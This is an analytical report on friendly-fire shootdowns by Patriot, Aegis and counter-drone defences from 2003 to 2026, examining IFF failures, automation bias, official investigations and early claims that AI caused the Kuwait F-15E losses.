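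American and British investigators emphasised different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or how the Army used it. The British account is more convincing, since a missing transponder reply shows only that an aircraft is unknown. Patriot classified this unknown aircraft as a missile because of its classification criteria, and the rules of engagement then allowed the crew to shoot it down.

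### An F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles (48 kilometres) south of Najaf. A radar that locks on follows one aircraft closely, usually to prepare for a shot. Cockpit equipment can warn the pilot of the lock, but it cannot show whether the crew on the ground will fire. The pilot launched an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. AP reported no American casualties.

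According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy missile system. He had good reason to take the warning seriously, because a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado the day before. Other aircrews had also found Patriot radars locking on to them. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes Benjamin Lambeth, a historian of the air campaign, who describes pilots manoeuvring hard, dropping radar-reflecting chaff and making "frantic calls" to controllers to get the Patriots to break their lock.

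Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the Patriot crew had left the system on automatic while taking cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch. The pilot's missile may have saved his life, but the Patriot never fired, and the public evidence does not show that it was about to. The Defense Science Board's public summary covers the incident in one sentence.

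Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct" but said it was considering changes to procedure, according to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. One change that commanders made created the conditions for the next shootdown.

### An order to get ready becomes an order to fire

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second check before each engagement.

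Under this arrangement, Patriot fired when three conditions were met: the system was in automatic mode, the computer had classified a track as a ballistic missile, and a launcher was ready. If the first two conditions were already met, readying a launcher made the system fire.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when a Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. Its battalion's command post also labelled the track a ballistic missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front reported the missile too, and its crew concluded that they were the target. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the command post then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, but he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The system launched, killing Lieutenant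 Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s. UPI (2003) reports that White had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last email home.

Press accounts of Central Command's published summary differ on what the command post ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that it ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary's wording, that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version. Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), an investigation for a Texas television station that came out ten months before the summary, also fits Hawley's version. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown and later relied on unnamed Army sources.

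His sources also said that the crew could have pressed a tab on their display to check whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but they fired before anyone did so. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display reclassified the second F/A-18 from "unknown" to a ballistic missile. The officers there had more time, and they checked the flight data and held fire despite orders to launch. If this account is right, crews could recognise the error with the equipment they had, provided they had time to look and were willing to delay firing.

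An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that Central Command had decided against any disciplinary action. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

### A misread aircraft or a track with nothing behind it

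Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command post had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Its summary did not explain how they had confused an aircraft with something much faster.

In Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, with no object at the displayed position. The battery fired a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that is designed to hit its target directly and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Ten years earlier, however, Hawley had written that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 itself, and the Defense Science Board described the incident the same way.

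The two explanations call for different remedies. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, narrower criteria or a working IFF could have saved it. If the track was false, the IFF challenge was directed at empty sky and would have received no reply even if White's transponder was working. Engineers would then have needed to remove the interference or help crews recognise its effects.

False tracks were common. A radar can display an object that doesn't exist if its receiver treats a stray signal as an echo. Riggs watched this happen in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army briefing, a battery in Jordan had already had trouble with false missile tracks, but nobody had told the units supporting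 the Marines in Kuwait. John Pike, a defence analyst who obtained the briefing, suggested that the computers made errors because so many radars were reporting separate tracks.

Interference would also explain why two batteries agreed. Central Command found that their reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, but their agreement was weak evidence if the same interference had affected both radars.

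Hawley's later version seems more likely, because it explains how a slow aircraft could appear to fly like a missile and his research team had read documents from the official inquiries. But he published no radar data, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so the question may never be settled.

### How much automation bias explains

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how such errors by Patriot crews had become almost inevitable. He was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation".

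Hawley's 2007 review traced this trust to decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully correct the problem and training did not prepare crews for it. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and trained them with what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills", which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board independently described the training in almost the same words, and added that it had not concentrated on identifying false alarms. Hawley concluded that the crews had automation bias, but that the engineers, trainers and commanders who had encouraged it bore much of the responsibility.

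Automation bias explains some of the evidence better than the rest. It requires evidence that contradicts the machine, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none, because the IFF was silent and they had no link to the wider air picture. They could be faulted for not waiting, but delay would have been fatal if a real missile had been coming. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 had contradictory evidence in the speed data, but apparently no time to read it. If Hawley is right, the tactical director lost track of which mode the batteries were in, rather than deciding to trust the computer's recommendation.

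The soldiers Riggs accompanied did not trust the system blindly. They had struggled for weeks to tell false tracks from real ones. His sources said that the track on 2 April looked unlike any false one they had seen, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The next day, the same battery's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its commanders had authority to shoot and had lost contact with the command post, but they held fire because they no longer trusted the display.

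Switching off automatic mode would probably not have been enough to prevent the shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The Ministry of Defence likewise describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as launching the missile themselves. Hawley argues that an automated system supervised by poorly trained people is in effect fully automatic, because they cannot tell when to overrule it. He also thinks that people in general are bad at staying alert through long uneventful periods and then taking over within seconds.

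Hawley says he warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper, and that an investigator told him it had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in 2003. The paper was not published until 2005, so readers cannot easily check how specific the warning was. Hawley claims only that researchers in his field can predict what kinds of errors will occur, not when or how often.

### Two in eleven, or two in 41,000

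Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. That rate describes the 2003 war fairly, but 11 engagements are too few to forecast the rate in another war. Even under identical conditions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

The Defense Science Board judged the same missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas. Other sensors confirmed eight of the intercepts, and the board considered the ninth probable. It also compared the two friendly-fire shootdowns with the 41,000 friendly sorties flown, a rate of one in 20,500.

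Both rates are correct. The 18 per cent is the share of Patriot shots that were mistakes, and one in 20,500 is the risk Patriot posed to a pilot on a single flight. The board explained that even a small risk could kill people because the roughly 60 Patriot units in the area possibly observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, each with an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error would be 86 per cent. A short series of successful tests could not reveal an error that rare.

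The board gave three main causes. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF then in use, "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had made a lasting repair. Air-defence units shared tracks so badly that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, better displays and training, and creating safe return corridors for aircraft.

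An Army briefing, which Government Executive obtained in 2003, had reached similar conclusions. It advised crews to operate Patriot manually, avoid isolated batteries and rely more on agreed routes and safe areas. It also reported that too many simultaneous challenges had overloaded aircraft transponders in earlier exercises, and that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

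These findings are compatible with Hawley's but differ in emphasis. Better IFF and shared tracks would have helped the Tornado most, but they would not have helped White much if the object on the display was never his jet.

### What changed, and whether it worked

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, made the quickest change. After White's death, it barred the units from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically approved the shot. There were no more Patriot launches in that war. The restriction protected aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a controller can approve a shot. Patriot could effectively no longer defend against such missiles, though no more Iraqi missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

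British commanders ordered changes to the Tornado so that every kind of IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. They also recommended that each aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a controller after take-off. Both measures address the fault on ZG710, which ground checks had missed. The American armed forces have since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5.

The Army changed Patriot's software and tried a larger command team. Until then, two people in a van had run each battery's engagements. The new Fire Coordination Center was meant to give the battalion a fuller air picture and have a larger team make the firing decisions there, as in the control room of an Aegis cruiser.

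Hawley, whose laboratory took part in a 2006 trial of the new software, reports that simulated fratricides and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent". He does not give a rate. The soldiers had not been trained properly, so the software, the poor training or both could have caused the errors. The Army's evaluators concluded that the software demanded more skill than the existing training standard provided. Hawley says his team nevertheless came under enormous pressure to support the software's release, with a promise that the Army would fix the problems later.

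According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

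This is evidence that the changes did not solve the problem, but it cannot show whether they reduced it. No public count of Patriot misidentifications per engagement since 2003 appears to exist. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and early reports blamed Patriot. However, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) does not name the weapon, so the incident cannot supply the missing data.

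### Why Aegis crews work differently

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis to show how much depends on the organisation using the machine. Both systems allow manual or automatic identification of tracks, and both can either recommend targets for a person to engage or fire automatically unless somebody intervenes. The researchers argue that the Army taught its crews to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy favours human ones. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, even when the equipment is in an automatic mode.

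The comparison is useful but not controlled. Patriot crews in 2003 were defending against ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do, and a cruiser has room for many more people than a van. The equipment also differs more than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Their table shows that Aegis crews can separately turn on automatic IFF challenges, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks. It lists only one automatic identification mode for Patriot, which fits Hawley's complaint that Patriot's automation was all-or-nothing.

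The Navy's caution also had limits. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warned officers that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to investigate a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they were to assume that the contact was an enemy. A Navy crew in a hurry could therefore make the same inference from silence that contributed to the Tornado shootdown.

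Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as their example of human judgement failing when the machine was right. They overstate the machine's part by writing that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, when it had only recorded a civil code. Their main conclusion, that neither trusting nor distrusting the computer removes the risk, still holds. Their paper was published in November 2024, a month before the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before that shootdown.

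## Friendly jets shot down in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

On 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed another. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es over Kuwait. All eight people aboard the four lost jets survived. The Navy has published a heavily redacted investigation of the Gettysburg case, which describes faulty identification equipment and a crew who did not know about the faults. Nobody appears to have published an investigation of the Kuwait case, but some commentators linked it to AI within days.

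### Two missiles in about a minute

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group, the ships and aircraft operating with the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. On 21 December, about a week after the carrier entered the Red Sea, its aircraft attacked the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis struck back with missiles and drones sooner than the cruiser's crew expected, and the crew then had good reason to expect another missile. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, writes that the group spent several hours defending itself.

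According to Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy's 152-page report, some radio messages went unanswered as the aircraft returned, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly jet had landed. Several had not, and two of those were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

The first jet had been refuelling others and was coming in to land. At 23:25 UTC, in the early hours of 22 December local time, the Gettysburg launched an SM-2 surface-to-air missile. The two airmen watched the missile climb and assumed its target was a drone they had been looking for themselves, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit the jet.

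The second jet had recently taken fuel from the first and was about a minute behind it. Its crew saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the pilot lighting the afterburners to outrun it, with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The airmen recalled seeing its motor burn out, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that it deactivated before impact, so it is unclear whether anyone on the ship stopped it. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

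At 23:25, the strike group's lawyer became the first person on its staff to see that something was wrong, after noticing friendly symbols on a track that had been identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, a staff officer, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet, but the delay was more dangerous for the third.

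### Faults in every source of identity

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a returning jet, and something had gone wrong with each. The table combines details from TWZ and Air Force Times.

| Source of identity | What it should have provided | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | An encrypted reply showing that the jet was friendly | Replies were out of date, did not appear or did not attach to the right track |
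| Link 16, the military data link | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | The link failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening |
| The cruiser's main radar | A continuous track of each jet | The crew reduced its coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the first shot |
| An E-2D radar aircraft overhead | A second view of the same sky | Its radar had problems |
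| The flight plan | Which jets were due back, and when | The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes, and the air-defence briefing did not reach every unit |

The Gettysburg's own equipment mishandled the IFF replies, whereas the Tornado lost in 2003 most likely had a failed transponder. One of the ship's problems involved the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into a single track. If the software does not attach a reply to the merged track, the crew still sees an unknown aircraft even though the jet has identified itself correctly.

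Link 16 could have made up for this. Every participant regularly sends a message with its position and identity. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the shootdown, explains that this happens automatically. The Navy's investigators listed a fault with these messages among the ship's deficiencies. The three-hour outage had ended about two hours before the shooting, so it can't be the whole explanation.

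The helicopter landing may also have mattered more than it seems. When a radar has followed an aircraft for an hour, the crew can see where it came from. If coverage returns when the aircraft is already close, they see a new track heading towards the ships. A jet on its final approach also resembles an anti-ship missile in that it is low, descending and slower than sound. This explanation of the mistake is an inference, but it fits the sequence of events.

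TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the Gettysburg was the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation, which included major upgrades to its air-defence equipment, so the ship's age was not the problem.

### Why a missing reply looked like a missile

The watch in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning. According to The Washington Times, the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Sailors had noticed the faults over the preceding weeks but had not reported them properly up the chain of command. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a figure of 11 breakdowns a day in the ship's identification systems, but attributes it only to "one account" of the report, so the figure needs confirmation.

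How much a missing reply means depends on how often a friendly jet fails to produce one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a missile never replies, that a friendly jet shows no reply with probability *m*, and that the crew considers a new track equally likely to be either. If no reply appears, the chance that the track is a missile is:

1 / (1 + *m*)

With good equipment, *m* might be 0.02, and the chance is 98 per cent. If the equipment loses half of all replies, the chance falls to 67 per cent, and one silent track in three is a friendly jet. The screen looks the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the condition of the equipment can tell them apart, and the people on watch had wrong information about it. They also wrongly believed that all the friendly jets had landed, which made a missile seem more likely before anyone looked for a reply.

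Investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports. This is a form of automation bias, because "multiple data points" indicated that the jets were friendly. The Patriot crews' computer in 2003 had classified a track as a missile, whereas the two F/A-18s were labelled "unknown". The ship's crew trusted their equipment to recognise any friendly jet, so they took its failure to do so as evidence of an enemy.

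### The captain and the rest of the fleet

The Navy's investigators concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. The captain, Justin Hodges, had lost awareness of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. But the investigators also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him, and that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown.

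Hodges left the ship about a month later. Several news reports say the Navy relieved him, which may suggest that it fired him. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the published report does not say whether he left for cause. The Navy redacted the names and any punishments, and a senior officer told reporters he felt no obligation to publish them. Hodges's departure is therefore weak evidence of how the Navy divided the blame.

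Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found watch crews across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not challenge what was happening, though their training required them to. The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and inexperienced crews.

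Part of that risk came from how little the ships had worked together. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and had rejoined it three days before the incident. Joint training before the deployment had also been short. An official on the group's staff told investigators he would have liked a group exercise longer than two days, because nobody had time to find out what did not work and try something else. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence that night, Hodges was surprised and called his superiors to object.

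Other ships had the same equipment fault. At the briefing on the report, a Navy officer said that the problem with passing IFF information between systems existed "across the board". More than 30 American surface warships had fought in the region over the two years. The Navy said it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, and had started 15 training initiatives. In December 2025, the officer said the repairs were still in progress. The Navy does not appear to have published a test showing how often a repaired ship still loses a friendly jet's identity during a raid.

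Other ships had the same fault, but no other American warship is known to have shot down a friendly jet in that campaign. The fault therefore did not make a shootdown inevitable, which supports part of the case against the captain. The comparison is imperfect, because other ships may have had better-trained crews or better luck, and it doesn't account for near misses that went unreported. A German frigate had also fired at an American drone in the same sea ten months earlier.

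Still, the IFF fault seems to have been necessary for the mistake. If the correct reply had appeared on the right track, the two jets would have been labelled friendly, and the crew would have had little reason to fire. Hodges was responsible for firing on a track he had not identified, but a new captain on the same ship would have inherited the faulty IFF, and so would dozens of others. The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives the opposite impression. It attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of challenge from the crew and of cohesion in the group, and does not mention IFF or Link 16.

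The Navy also judged Hodges more severely than it had judged Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, even though Rogers's computer had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. A crew with unreliable equipment deserves more sympathy, but it also has more reason to wait before firing. The investigators' criticism is strongest on this point because they thought Hodges could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and his crew's weaknesses beforehand.

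### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against countries around the Gulf. U.S. Central Command says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" mistakenly shot down three F-15Es over Kuwait at 23:03 American eastern time on 1 March, shortly after seven in the morning on 2 March in Kuwait. Its statement, issued that day, describes active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. It says that all six airmen ejected safely and that the cause was under investigation.

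Kuwait was slower to give the cause. Its defence ministry at first said only that "several" American aircraft had crashed, according to Janes. It later acknowledged the mistake.

The official statement did not name a weapon. "Air defences" often means ground-based missile batteries but can include fighters. Early rumours blamed a ground-based system. By 3 March, people familiar with the case had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*, said a single Kuwaiti pilot launched three missiles at the jets after radar had detected them flying towards Kuwaiti forces. Central Command declined to comment on either report.

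Some physical evidence supports the fighter theory. Videos appear to show one F-15E spinning towards the ground with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six airmen suggested shots from behind, probably by heat-seeking missiles with small warheads. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* also describes the damage as consistent with an air-to-air missile, though TWZ could not confirm the report. Survival alone is weaker evidence than the pilot suggested, because the crew of the F/A-18F in the Red Sea survived a large surface-to-air missile by seeing it coming and ejecting in time. But it seems less likely that three crews would all manage this within a few minutes.

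The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show the Kuwaiti jet firing from within visual range. If it is genuine, the pilot was probably close enough to recognise the U.S. aircraft by sight. The article says he would then have shot them down "deliberately", but a pilot can fire deliberately at an aircraft he has misidentified. The footage could not show what he believed he was looking at or what a controller had told him.

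The former pilot called the shootdown "perplexing" because allied crews have a procedure to prevent it. They first send an IFF challenge, and if no friendly reply comes back, they fly close enough to identify the aircraft by eye. He said a missing reply alone does not justify firing at an aircraft that shows no hostile intent. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, or whether the Kuwaiti pilot sent a challenge.

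The three F-15Es may have been lost to a single mistake. If they were flying together and the pilot judged one to be hostile, he may have treated all three as hostile, a danger the Joint Chiefs of Staff call "guilt by association". Kuwaiti forces were also nervous. A day earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba.

Seven months later, there appears to be no published finding about the cause. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on 24 September that the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to the American Congress, lists the three jets among friendly-fire losses. The listing agrees with the official statement but does not identify the weapon or explain the error.

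### The Iranian pilots' account

On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said they had raided Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait. According to Binnie's summary in *Iran conflict 2026*, they said they had flown two F-5s, small fighters of an old American design, keeping radio silence and staying below 50 feet (15 metres) to avoid detection. They said the raid confused the Kuwaiti military so badly that one of its fighters shot down American F-15s on their way to Iran.

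Some of this is plausible. Central Command mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft, and a surprise raid by crewed fighters would have made Kuwaiti pilots more likely to assume an approaching jet was hostile. But the men hid their faces, wore no insignia and spoke on a state broadcaster with an interest in presenting the losses as an Iranian success. Even if they did fly the raid, they could not have known what the Kuwaiti pilot had seen or why he fired.

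The timing of the raid is also uncertain. Binnie reports that the men placed it on the second day of the war, 1 March, but the shootdown happened on the morning of 2 March in Kuwait. The dates could still agree if the men were counting 24-hour periods from the first strikes, or if the American date influenced their account. Radar recordings with timestamps for the Iranian jets' arrival and the F-15E losses would show whether the raid came just before the shootdown.

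The men did not claim to have imitated American aircraft or interfered with IFF. If their account is true, flying low hid them from radar and the misidentification was a lucky side effect.

### AI as a suspect before anyone knew the weapon

On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated the shootdown as a warning about automated weapons. The article mentioned the report about a Kuwaiti F/A-18 but said "the general consensus" pointed to a Patriot missile. Two days earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources had dropped surface-to-air fire as the leading theory.

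Patriot was a reasonable early suspect because Kuwait has Patriot batteries and American crews had shot down two friendly jets with the system in 2003, both of which the article cited. The timing also encouraged a connection with AI, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just been in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. But the article identified no AI component in Patriot. It also acknowledged near the end, though not in the headline, that nobody might ever know whether software, people or both had been at fault.

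The argument has a second gap, which would remain even if a Patriot had fired. Patriot's errors in 2003 involved no learned classifier, so investigators would have to show that one was present this time and that it caused the shot. They would need several kinds of evidence:

- Missile fragments and launch records, to establish which weapon fired and who or what ordered the launch.
- The exact software version and its design documents, to establish whether a learned model took part in identification at all.
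- Time-stamped logs of the sensor data, IFF challenges and replies, and every identity the system assigned. The wrong identity must have appeared before the decision to fire.
- Radio recordings and interviews, to establish whether the person who fired relied on that identity or had other reasons.
- A replay of the recorded data through the same software, first as it was and then with the correct identity. If the weapon or crew would probably have fired in both cases, the model's error was not decisive.

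To show that an adversary had deceived the model, investigators would need further evidence, such as a pattern on the aircraft that changed the model's output in the replay, or signs that someone had tampered with the model's training data.

None of this evidence is public for Kuwait. If the reports that a fighter fired are correct, an AI explanation is much less likely, since a pilot apparently chose the target and launched the missiles. A ground controller or data link might still have given him a wrong identity produced by software, but only the recordings could show this. It is also too early to rule out a ground-based weapon, because the case for the F/A-18 still rests on anonymous sources, one damaged tail and an unverified video.

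The Gettysburg investigation is a useful comparison because it found a software fault in how the ship's equipment handled and shared IFF replies. The published findings do not attribute the error to a learned classifier, so anyone who blamed "AI" in December 2024 would have been right to suspect software but wrong about the kind. The Navy took almost a year to publish the findings. On the same timetable, a report on Kuwait would not appear until early 2027, and it might take longer because two governments hold the evidence.

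## Counter-drone errors from Tower 22 to the Texas border

Troops can identify a fighter jet by its transponder or by radioing its crew, but with most small drones they can do neither. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, four minutes after an unknown object had appeared on the base's radar. In February 2026, American troops at Fort Hancock, Texas, used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the US border agency. Neither the missed threat in Jordan nor the false alarm in Texas required an adversary to deceive a computer.

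### Three accounts of Tower 22

Tower 22, on Jordan's border with Syria and Iraq, housed about 350 troops. Early on 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The American government blamed Iran-backed militias.

The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials who said that the crew may have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning to the base, and that this was why nobody tried to shoot it down.

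About a week after the attack, the military's initial assessment was instead that American forces had probably never detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low, according to Horton, Nakashima and Oakford in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected*. They also reported that the base had no weapon that could shoot it down.

The Army's later investigation supports neither explanation fully. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, which runs to more than 4,500 pages, though the Army withheld over half of it. At 5.30 that morning, the watch team was following an American drone at the end of a surveillance flight. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept watching the American drone as it came in to land, and the base's powerful surveillance camera stayed pointed at it too. The attacking drone exploded at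 5.35.

Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The officials quoted on the first day were right that an American drone was landing, but that drone seems to have distracted the crew. The published findings do not show that anyone labelled the attacker as friendly.

The crew, however, told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They described two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. One of those objects may have been the attacking drone, in which case the crew mistook it for something harmless rather than for an American drone.

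No learned classifier is known to have influenced the decision. The radars did not classify incoming objects as drones, which the investigators listed as a contributing factor, so the crew had to identify the unknown object themselves. A classifier might have drawn their attention to the object by labelling it "drone", but it would have confirmed their mistake if it had labelled it "bird".

The Washington Post reports that the attackers may have programmed their drone to arrive while an American drone was landing, expecting the crew to have a limited view of other threats at that time. They would have needed to know when American drones usually landed, but nothing about the base's software.

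### What the crew could have done in four minutes

A commentary from the Jewish Policy Center disputed the first account, arguing that American short-range air-defence weapons such as the Stinger missile have IFF and most American military drones carry miniature transponders, so a crew with such a weapon would not have confused the two aircraft. But Tower 22 had no such weapon. The Army found that the base's only counter-drone defences were electronic systems meant to disable drones or throw them off course. The Intercept (2024) noted a press report that the base also had Coyote interceptors, small missiles that can circle before they attack, but the Army had not confirmed this.

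The commentary also claimed that an operator must treat an aircraft as a threat if it does not send the correct code. This is a dangerous rule for firing, because a missing reply only means the aircraft is unidentified. It would have been a sensible rule for sounding an alarm at Tower 22, where a mistaken order to take cover would only have disturbed the troops' sleep.

If commanders would accept 100 needless alarms in exchange for warning of one real attack, the crew should sound the alarm whenever an object has about a 1 per cent chance of being an attack drone. A 1 per cent chance is far too low to justify firing a missile. Radars often pick up birds, however, so this rule could send troops running to the bunkers several times a night, and they may stop responding.

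About 90 minutes before the attack, the base received an intelligence report that militias were discussing a drone attack on social media, and the second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant. But an enlisted leader instead of an officer was in charge of the night shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The crew were also exhausted and inadequately trained.

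More senior commanders had left the crew with poor equipment. Four months earlier, Army Central, which oversees Army operations in the Middle East, had refused the base an air-defence system that could shoot down drones. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to prepare for deployment. Army Central also refused the base a radar that was better at detecting drones. After the attack, the Army shortened night shifts from 12 hours to eight, assigned more leaders to the base and held more training. Those changes address the crew's failure to react, but a crew using the same radar would still have to tell drones from birds.

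### Two laser shots in Texas

Staff from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that polices the American border, fired the laser near El Paso. One of CBP's own drones was the target at Fort Hancock, about 50 miles (80 kilometres) away. The table gives the most likely version of both Texas incidents.

| | Near El Paso | Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the shot | Monday 9 February 2026 | Wednesday 25 February 2026 |
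| Who fired | CBP staff, with a laser on loan from the Pentagon | American troops |
| What they thought they saw | Drones flown by Mexican drug cartels | A threatening drone in military airspace |
| What it was | Probably foil party balloons | A CBP drone |
| Missing step | The aviation regulator had not finished its safety review | CBP had not told the military about the flight |
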